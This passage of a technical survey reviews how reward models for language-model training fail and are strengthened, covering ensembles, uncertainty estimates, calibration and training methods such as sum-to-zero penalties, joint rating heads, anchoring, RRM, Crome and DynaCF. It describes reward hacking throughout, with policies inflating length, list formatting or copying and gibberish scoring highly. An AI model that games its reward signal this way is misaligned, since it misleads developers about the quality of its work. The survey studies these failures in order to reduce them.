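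"Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking" compares two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a finetune ensemble start from the same pretrained model, while those of a pretrain ensemble start from models pretrained with different seeds. Each ensemble selected summaries of Reddit posts by the mean of its members' scores, and a larger reward model judged how often the selected summary beat one from the starting policy. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the win rate averaged 85.3% for single models, 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble.

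This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too alike when they share a pretrained model. The method of combining scores mattered less. Taking the mean was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the lowest score generally did worse than the alternatives.

In reinforcement learning, pretrain ensembles also gave more reward at a given KL divergence than single models or finetune ensembles. The larger reward model's scores still fell in some runs, most often for policies trained with a single model and least often for those trained with a pretrain ensemble. Evaluation with a separate language model, not trained on the same preference data, showed more overoptimization. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same errors as the ensembles it was evaluating.

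The team then looked for features that training had exaggerated. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, roughly 50% of answers were lists for the policy trained with the ensemble and for three of the policies trained with its individual members. For Reddit posts, summaries trained with the ensemble became twice as long and copied twice as much text. For news articles, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left fewer facts to get wrong. These are real examples of answer C in the table of penalised scores, where the penalty can't help because all members reward the same fault.

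Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Ensemble members that fit the data in similar ways may also extrapolate similarly to unfamiliar text. The team warns that dropout may fail in the same way because its estimates also don't depend on distance from the training data.

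Pretraining a large language model five times would be too expensive for most developers. They could instead build the ensemble members on different existing models, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, because reward models built on different base models inherit different biases. The members would still share any errors in the preference data.

### Disagreement and quality

Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between reward models predicts the quality of a response. They trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model, then correlated the models' disagreement with the gold reward. The correlation was −0.70 on responses from their adversarial search but only −0.05 on ordinary responses from the starting policy, where disagreement was almost useless as a sign of poor quality.

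The sign of the error probably explains much of this contrast. Ensemble members may disagree about an ordinary response because one of them overrates it or because one underrates it, so disagreement can indicate the size of an error without indicating its direction. Gleave and Irving found a weak positive correlation between disagreement and the size of the error, which is consistent with a near-zero correlation between disagreement and quality. A search for high scores mostly finds overrated responses, so strong disagreement about a response found this way usually means that it is worse than its score suggests.

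The −0.70 figure is also specific to this search, which looked for responses that one reward model scored above average and the other scored very low. The models' disagreement on these responses therefore largely reflects how low the second model's score was. Ordinary training does not search for disagreement, so the overrated responses it produces may show a weaker relationship.

Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalizing all disagreement may add noise to training. A developer could instead penalize only disagreement above a threshold. Bukharin and colleagues used a similar threshold to choose examples for retraining, keeping only responses whose disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.

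### Comparing the methods directly

Most of these experiments tested one kind of uncertainty estimate, but *RewardUQ* compares head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The ETH Zurich team trained them on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench. Some models started from general Qwen3 language models and others from Skywork reward models built on Qwen3.

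Each method gives every response an interval around its score. The team counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With a denoting accuracy, the main measure is

RS = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where CT is the share of all pairs on which the model is confident and right, and CF is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident about 40 of those, but is also confident about 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Then CT is 0.40, CF is 0.04 and the score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. Very wide intervals would make every prediction unconfident and give a score of zero.

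The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but did worse than the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size affected the results most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model, whose hidden states had already been adapted to judging responses. With a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which also train the rest of the network. The team notes that most earlier work started from general models and might have done better with reward models.

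Some of that advantage may come from the Skywork models' earlier training on about 26 million preference pairs. The RewardBench questions may be closer to their training data than to that of a model trained only on UltraFeedback.

Gains diminished as models grew, which the team attributes to greater overconfidence. Confident errors did not fall as quickly as confident correct predictions rose. Even the small Qwen3 0.6B, whose predictions clustered around 0.5, was slightly overconfident when it gave a high probability. Calibration was reasonable overall, with an expected calibration error (ECE) mostly below 0.10.

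*RewardUQ* did not use any of these estimates in reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which one would best prevent overoptimization. An estimate that works well on benchmark pairs may fail on the responses a policy learns to write.

### Detecting unfamiliar text from the scores

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text using only a pair's two scores. This requires neither the training data nor access to the model's hidden states. They adapted the energy score, which researchers use to detect unusual inputs to image classifiers:

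energy = −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂)

High energy, which results from low scores, suggests that a text is unfamiliar. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give an energy of −2.2. The team tested this on their translated summary pairs using AUROC, the probability that a random translated pair has higher energy than a random English one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| What was translated | AUROC | Share misclassified at the 95% threshold |
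|---|---|---|
| Responses only | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompts only | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

By the usual convention, the 95% threshold lets through 95% of the familiar pairs. The last column shows how many translated pairs also get through. If a developer screened 1,000 pairs, 50 of which had translated responses, the detector would flag about 48 familiar pairs and 14 translated ones, and would miss the other 36 translated pairs.

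Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar text would flag many correct rankings and miss some errors, because the reward model ranked most of the translated pairs correctly and some of the English ones wrongly. The detector's weakness on prompts matters less, because translating the prompts hardly lowered the reward model's accuracy.

The energy score also depends on the overall level of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training does not constrain. Adding 100 to both scores changes the energy from −2.2 to −102.2 without changing the predicted preference. The detector therefore works only if unfamiliar text happens to get lower scores. But some newer reward models score Hindi text higher than the same content in English, so the energy score would mark the Hindi as more familiar.

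### Putting prompts on a common scale

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, use "calibration" in a different sense. They replace each score with its standing among the starting policy's own responses to the same prompt:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ · P(r(x, y) = r(x, z))

A response's calibrated reward is the probability that it scores higher than a random response to the same prompt from the starting policy. If a tax answer scores 3.1 and beats 90 of 100 sampled answers, its calibrated reward is about 0.90. A poem that scores 4.6 but beats only 40 of 100 sampled poems gets about 0.40. Calibration removes the effect of any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, and of differences between prompts in how widely scores are spread.

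The new reward is always between 0 and 1, so no single response can receive an enormous reward. Once a response beats everything the starting policy is likely to write, raising its original score further brings no benefit. Balashankar and colleagues report that calibration reduces reward hacking. They then transform the calibrated reward to suit how developers will use the policy, such as best-of-N sampling, and report win rates 3 to 8% better than those of existing methods.

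Calibration of this kind doesn't correct the ranking. If a reward model scores gibberish above every sampled answer, the gibberish gets a calibrated reward of 1. A high calibrated reward also doesn't mean an answer is good, because the best of 100 wrong answers gets a reward of almost 1. A developer who filtered training data by calibrated reward would accept the same share of the starting policy's answers to every prompt, even prompts the policy can't answer correctly.

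### Recalibrating on familiar data

Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing every score gap by a constant T, called the temperature:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / T)

Temperature scaling divides a reward model's scores by a positive constant T, chosen so that the predicted preference probabilities match how often the model ranks held-out pairs correctly. With T = 2, a gap of 1.5 points implies a preference probability of 0.68 instead of 0.82. Dividing by T doesn't change which response scores higher, so accuracy and best-of-N choices stay the same. In reinforcement learning, it has the same effect on the optimal policy as making the KL penalty T times as strong.

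A temperature chosen on familiar pairs can be wrong for unfamiliar ones, because the same score gap may correspond to a different chance of being right. LeVine and colleagues' reward model, for example, was overconfident on English pairs. If recalibration lowered its confidence everywhere by the amount needed to correct this, the model would still be about 5.5 points overconfident on translated summaries and would become about 3.7 points underconfident on translated prompts.

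Conformal prediction gives a formal guarantee but has a similar limit. For each held-out pair, a developer records the rejected response's score minus the preferred one's, which is usually negative. Suppose 90% of these values are at most 1.2. On new pairs, the developer accepts the model's ranking only if the gap between the two scores exceeds 1.2, and otherwise treats the pair as undecided. At most about 10% of all new pairs will then get a wrong ranking, if they come from the same distribution as the held-out pairs.

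Other versions of the method give more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this as a direction for future work on reward models. The weighting requires some held-out examples of every kind of text and an estimate of how much more common each kind is in the new data than in the old. This is hard for responses found by search, because the held-out data may contain nothing like them.

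### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

Developers can also use an uncertainty estimate to decide which responses need a more expensive check. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Xu and colleagues that sends hard cases to a stronger language-model judge. Such a method can help more when the uncertain cases are the ones the reward model gets wrong.

Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, a stronger judge ranks 90% correctly, and the developer can send only 20% of pairs to the judge. Choosing those pairs at random raises overall accuracy to 82%. If the developer instead chooses them using the uncertainty estimate, and the reward model is right on only 55% of them while the judge is still right on 90%, overall accuracy rises to 87%. If these pairs are also hard for the judge, which gets only 75% of them right, overall accuracy is 84%.

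If a developer sends a stronger judge the pairs with predictions near 0.5, some calls will be wasted on pairs that split annotators evenly, because the judge can't predict a split vote much better than the reward model can. Sending pairs on which ensemble members disagree avoids some of this waste, but responses that every member overrates would never reach the judge. The developer would also need to send some high-scoring responses on which the members agree.

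## Training reward models to generalise better

Uncertainty estimates help developers work around a reward model's errors, while training can remove some of them. Paraphrase penalties, projection, prefix-consistency training and adversarial retraining each target a known weakness. The methods below aim to make reward models score unfamiliar text more accurately in general, by changing the loss, the hidden state or the data.

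### Keeping the scores centred

With a linear head, the score is a product of three quantities:

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

Here ‖w‖ is the norm (length) of the head's weight vector, ‖h‖ is the norm of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between the two vectors. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Bradley–Terry loss makes ‖h‖ vary too much. The loss falls as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses widens. Because ‖w‖ stayed close to 1 in the paper's runs, training widened this gap largely by pushing the two responses' hidden states apart, and the distance between them grew and became more uneven as training went on.

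Uneven norms alone can change a ranking. Suppose two hidden states point in the same direction, with cos ψ = 0.1, and have norms of 176 and 184. Their scores are 17.6 and 18.4, so the reward model gives the second response a 69% chance of being preferred.

The proposed remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss for each batch of B pairs:

penalty = λ · [(1 / 2B) · Σ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))]²

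The paper's formula for the penalty is the square of the batch's average score. Scores of +50 and −50 cancel out in that average, so the formula doesn't directly penalise extreme scores. However, the gradient in the paper is for a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. Only that version matches the team's explanation that the penalty restrains outliers, and it is unclear from the paper which one they used.

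To test the method, the team trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models, with labels from ArmoRM as the gold standard. They then tested every combination of familiar and new prompts with responses from familiar and new language models. They report accuracy for the first combination and Kendall's τ for the others. Since τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, (1 + τ)/2 puts all four on one scale. These are averages over four reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters:

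| Prompts | Models that wrote the responses | Standard loss | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| New | Familiar | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Familiar | New | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| New | New | 78.2% | 79.0% |

The standard model scores almost as well on new prompts, but about five points lower on responses from new models. LeVine and colleagues found the same asymmetry with translated text. Some of the five-point drop may reflect harder comparisons, because the four new models are all small, whereas the original 17 range from Pythia-12B to GPT-4. The penalty recovers less than one point on average.

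Two other losses test the explanation. One pushes preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it, which widens the gap further. It did worse than the standard loss in all 16 comparisons. The other divides the score gap by the size of the two scores to remove the effect of the norm, and it also did worse every time. The norm therefore seems to carry useful information, even if too much variation in it does harm.

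The penalty had a clearer effect on reinforcement learning than on accuracy. When Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each kind of reward model, the gold reward stagnated in the second half of training with the standard model but kept rising with the penalised one. Centring the scores can't explain this by itself, because the algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, so any constant added to all their scores cancels.

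In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalised model led to answers 39% shorter than the standard model did, and to a win rate of 9.0% instead of 8.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark that adjusts for length. The standard model was Skywork's published one, so other differences in training may have contributed.

On RM-Bench, overall accuracy stayed at 70% with the penalty. The strongest setting raised accuracy from 47.8% to 55.7% on Hard pairs, where the better answer is the plainer one, but lowered it from 88.4% to 81.9% on Easy pairs.

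### Adding a second training task

Another way to influence the hidden state is to keep training the model to generate text while it learns preferences. GRM (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does this by keeping the base model's next-token layer alongside the new reward head and giving the text-generation loss a small weight. Both layers use the same hidden state, so it has to stay useful for language modelling while it adapts to preferences.

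Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use ratings as the second task. Their reward model has one head for overall preference and another that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity:

loss = −log σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻)) + ‖Wh − ratings‖²

The two loss terms can be trained on different responses. Predicting the ratings requires the hidden state to represent correctness and verbosity separately, even if they nearly always rise together in the preference pairs. The preference head could still reward verbosity, since its own loss hasn't changed. After training, developers can drop the rating head.

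The team trained Gemma-2B reward models on two amounts of data from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets, and tested them on two other datasets. It also trained the joint model on HelpSteer2, which has about 20,000 human-rated responses.

| Training | 40,000 pairs: familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench | 400,000 pairs: familiar data | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
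| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM | 71.3% | 75.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Joint training | 72.9% | 77.4% | 73.0% | 76.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |

GRM and joint training both helped more on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than on data similar to the training data. On MT-Bench, which covers multi-turn chat, joint training was hardly better than GRM.

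Zhang and colleagues also report that GRM is unstable. Its RewardBench score ranged from about 45 to 65 as they varied the weight on text generation from 0.01 to 10, and stayed below the standard model's. But GRM scores higher than the standard model in their main results, which use the GRM figures from its original paper. A weight of 10 is also a thousand times the one they used elsewhere, so the test mainly shows that GRM needs a suitable weight.

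### Optimising on prompts from another dataset

To test reward models under optimisation, Zhang and colleagues trained them on about 80,000 Skywork pairs and used them with prompts from Unified-Feedback. They optimised a Gemma-2B policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty, and also ran best-of-N with N up to 405. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Unified-Feedback provided the gold reward.

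With reward models built on Gemma-2B, the earlier methods each improved gold reward in only one of the two tests. With GRM, gold reward rose under PPO but fell as N grew in best-of-N sampling. With ODIN, which trains separate heads for quality and length, gold reward rose modestly as N grew but fell under PPO. With joint training, it rose in both tests.

The benefit came from sharing one hidden state as well as from the ratings. The team also trained a preference model and a rating model separately and averaged their scores. This combination beat GRM and ODIN but did worse than the standard reward model in best-of-N because the rating model was weak, a problem the shared hidden state avoided.

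The team concludes that leading methods fail when the prompts come from a new distribution, but only their results with small reward models support this. When they repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B, neither the standard model nor GRM showed clear overoptimization, although joint training still gave a higher gold reward. GRM's gold reward also rose and then fell under PPO when the prompts came from the training distribution, so the failure can occur without a change of prompts.

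Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference head is enough. Under certain conditions, including a positive correlation between ratings and preferences, a response's average predicted rating is at least c · r − ε, where r is its preference score and c and ε are constants. A higher score raises this lower bound, but the bound may still be too low to be useful. If c is 0.5 and ε is 3, a score of 4 guarantees only that the average predicted rating is at least −1. The proof also replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error.

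There is other evidence that richer labels help. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares reward models trained on ratings of HelpSteer2 responses with ones trained on choices between the same responses. Across many base models, those trained on ratings did much better. *RM-Distiller* (2026) uses a generative model as the teacher for a reward model. The resulting model still performed well on EvalBiasBench, a test of superficial biases on which an ordinary Bradley–Terry model did very poorly.

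Gains from a teacher are less consistent when the student is itself a generative judge. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains specialist judges in three domains and then teaches one general student to imitate them. Compared with a judge trained on all three domains at once, the student was 5.3 points better at picking the best piece of creative writing from several candidates, but 2.8 points worse at comparing two pieces.

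### Anchoring the hidden state

GRM protects the hidden state indirectly, through a second task, whereas Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) penalise changes to it directly in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a small reward model labels the pairs that a larger one learns from. Researchers use this set-up to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

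Their method, Representation Anchoring, runs a frozen copy of the original base model alongside the reward model during training. For each response, it measures how far the final layer's hidden states have moved:

D(x, y) = average over response tokens of ‖h − h_ref‖² / d

where h_ref is the frozen copy's hidden state and d is the number of entries in it. The loss adds λ times this distance for both responses in a pair. Training takes about 14% longer, and scoring takes no extra time because developers discard the copy.

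In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned from the original HelpSteer3 labels and then labelled new pairs for an 8-billion-parameter student.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (familiar) | Anthropic's helpfulness data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, standard training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, stopped early | 76.5% | 56.8% | 70.2% |
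| Student, penalty on weight changes | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Same large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Anchoring almost closes the gap with the model trained on the original labels, but this is a favourable case, and the team also chose λ using this experiment. The weakest of the three settings worked best, so some movement of the hidden state is useful.

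The average gain was much smaller. Across 24 combinations of training and test datasets, the standard student scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on the test dataset's own labels, and the anchored student scored 5.5 points below. Training the student on the original labels of its own dataset would still leave a gap of 5.2 points. Anchoring therefore removes most of the loss from weak labels but does little to reduce the loss from changing datasets, which accounts for most of the gap.

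Le and colleagues can't tell which part of that change matters most, because the datasets differ in their prompts, response styles and annotators at once. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. For Qwen models, anchoring failed when the student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on the Anthropic data. The student scored 56.8%, below its teacher's 59.4%. Training on the original labels gave 58.4%, also below the teacher. When the datasets were swapped, the anchored student scored 70.6% on HelpSteer3, nine points above its teacher.

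Keeping the hidden state close to the base model's may also preserve unwanted traits. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit differences in values from their base models, and Le and colleagues' accuracy tests wouldn't detect these differences.

### Off-topic ties and targeted edits

Developers can also keep the loss mostly unchanged and add training pairs that separate quality from superficial cues. RRM, another method from 2024, pairs prompts with answers written for other prompts. It labels an answer that addresses the prompt as better than an off-topic one, and two off-topic answers as a tie.

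The ties act on b(y), the part of a score that depends only on the response. If neither answer has anything to do with the prompt, c(x, y) should be about equally low for both, so they can tie only if their b(y) values are close. For a score gap Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is 0.69 when Δ is 0 and 1.13 when it is 2. If a reward model gives longer answers 2 extra points regardless of the prompt, these pairs push it to stop, and nobody has to identify length as the problem beforehand. The same pressure may also weaken a justified preference, such as one for clear writing.

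Srivastava and colleagues trained their baselines for comparison with their new method, Crome, which adds edited answers to the training data. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places both versions under an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. If a rewrite that improves accuracy also makes the answer longer, the first pair rewards both changes, but the tie discourages the reward model from scoring an answer higher just for being longer.

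The team trained Bradley–Terry models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench:

| Base model | Average: standard | RRM | Crome | Safety: standard | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 68.0% | 72.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 60.0% |

Crome's advantage over RRM was largest on Safety, which is very different from the general chat in the training data. On Chat Hard, RRM did better than Crome with two of the three base models.

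Srivastava and colleagues also tested reworded pairs, using their own reconstruction of reWordBench. Here the reward models read both responses together, and an open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, wrote the edits. Accuracy on reworded pairs was 60.0% with standard training, 64.7% with RRM and 67.9% with Crome. But Crome was also more accurate on the original pairs, and rewording lowered its accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 17.9 for RRM and 20.6 for standard training. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on reworded pairs therefore comes from its higher accuracy in general.

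Off-topic ties gave the best RewardBench results of the kinds of tie tested. The ties that worked best on reworded pairs were made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content, then labelling the two as a tie.

In best-of-N selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to RRM's about twice as often as the reverse, both at N = 4 (28% to 14%) and at N = 32 (45% to 22%). Ties became rarer as N grew. On harmful prompts, Crome's lead widened with N, and the responses it selected complied with the request less often than those selected by the other reward models.

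### Giving fragile pairs less weight

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, also edit responses but don't train on the edited versions. Fixed rules remove surface features such as formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the preferred response. If this greatly changes its lead over the rejected response, the reward model is probably relying on those features, and the pair gets less weight in the loss:

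weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

The sensitivity s is the average absolute change in the score gap, plus a penalty if the ranking flips. If an edit reduces the gap from 1.5 to 1.1, s is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. The measure does not account for the gap's original size, so a fall from 8 to 7 gives the minimum weight of 0.1, even though the ranking was never close to flipping.

The method recomputes the weights throughout training because the model's reliance on each cue changes. A Qwen3-4B reward model scored 73.1% on RM-Bench with the full method, but 66.4% when the weights were computed only once, before training. This was lower than the 69.0% it scored with standard training.

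Most of the gain came from the Hard pairs, where accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on Easy pairs changed by no more than 0.2 points, so DynaCF avoided the trade-off that came with the sum-to-zero penalty on the same benchmark. The larger model gained almost nothing on RewardBench 2 (67.9% to 68.0%).

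### More pairs or better labels

Collecting more preference data is an alternative to these methods, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it helped less than adding the HelpSteer2 ratings. Increasing the number of pairs from 40,000 to 400,000 raised the standard model's accuracy by 3.3 points on familiar data, 3.1 on HHH Alignment and 2.1 on MT-Bench. The joint model, trained on the ratings and 40,000 pairs, beat the standard model trained on 400,000 pairs on all three tests.

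It is less clear that a small, carefully labelled dataset is better than a large one. When Zhang and colleagues trained on ratings alone, Gemma-2B scored higher on RewardBench with HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses than with 240,000 responses rated by GPT models (55.8% to 50.6%). Mistral-7B scored higher with the larger set (76.3% to 66.0%).

Hong and colleagues instead conclude from the five-point loss on responses from new models that preference data should include responses from many language models. Even after training on about 26 million preference pairs, the Skywork models still gave high scores to gibberish optimised to raise their scores.

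### Which gains hold under optimisation

These studies used different base models, training data and tests, so their gains can't be ranked. They also differ in how hard they optimised against the improved scores.

| Method | Unfamiliar inputs tested | Result under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero penalty | New prompts and responses from new models | Gold reward kept rising in reinforcement learning |
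| GRM | Other preference datasets | Mixed in PPO and best-of-405 |
| Joint training with ratings | Other preference datasets | Gold reward kept rising in PPO and best-of-405 |
| Representation Anchoring | Other preference datasets | Better choices in best-of-4 |
| RRM | Other subjects and reworded pairs | Worse than Crome in best-of-32 |
| Crome | Other subjects and reworded pairs | Better choices in best-of-32 |
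| DynaCF | Pairs where style and quality conflict | Not tested |

Best-of-4 moves only 0.6 nats from the starting policy and best-of-32 moves 2.5, while Hong and colleagues' policies moved about 15. The results for anchoring and Crome are therefore weak evidence of how either method would work in reinforcement learning. The sum-to-zero penalty and joint training are the best supported for that use, although the policies tested had only 1.5 to 2 billion parameters and other models, not people, judged the results.
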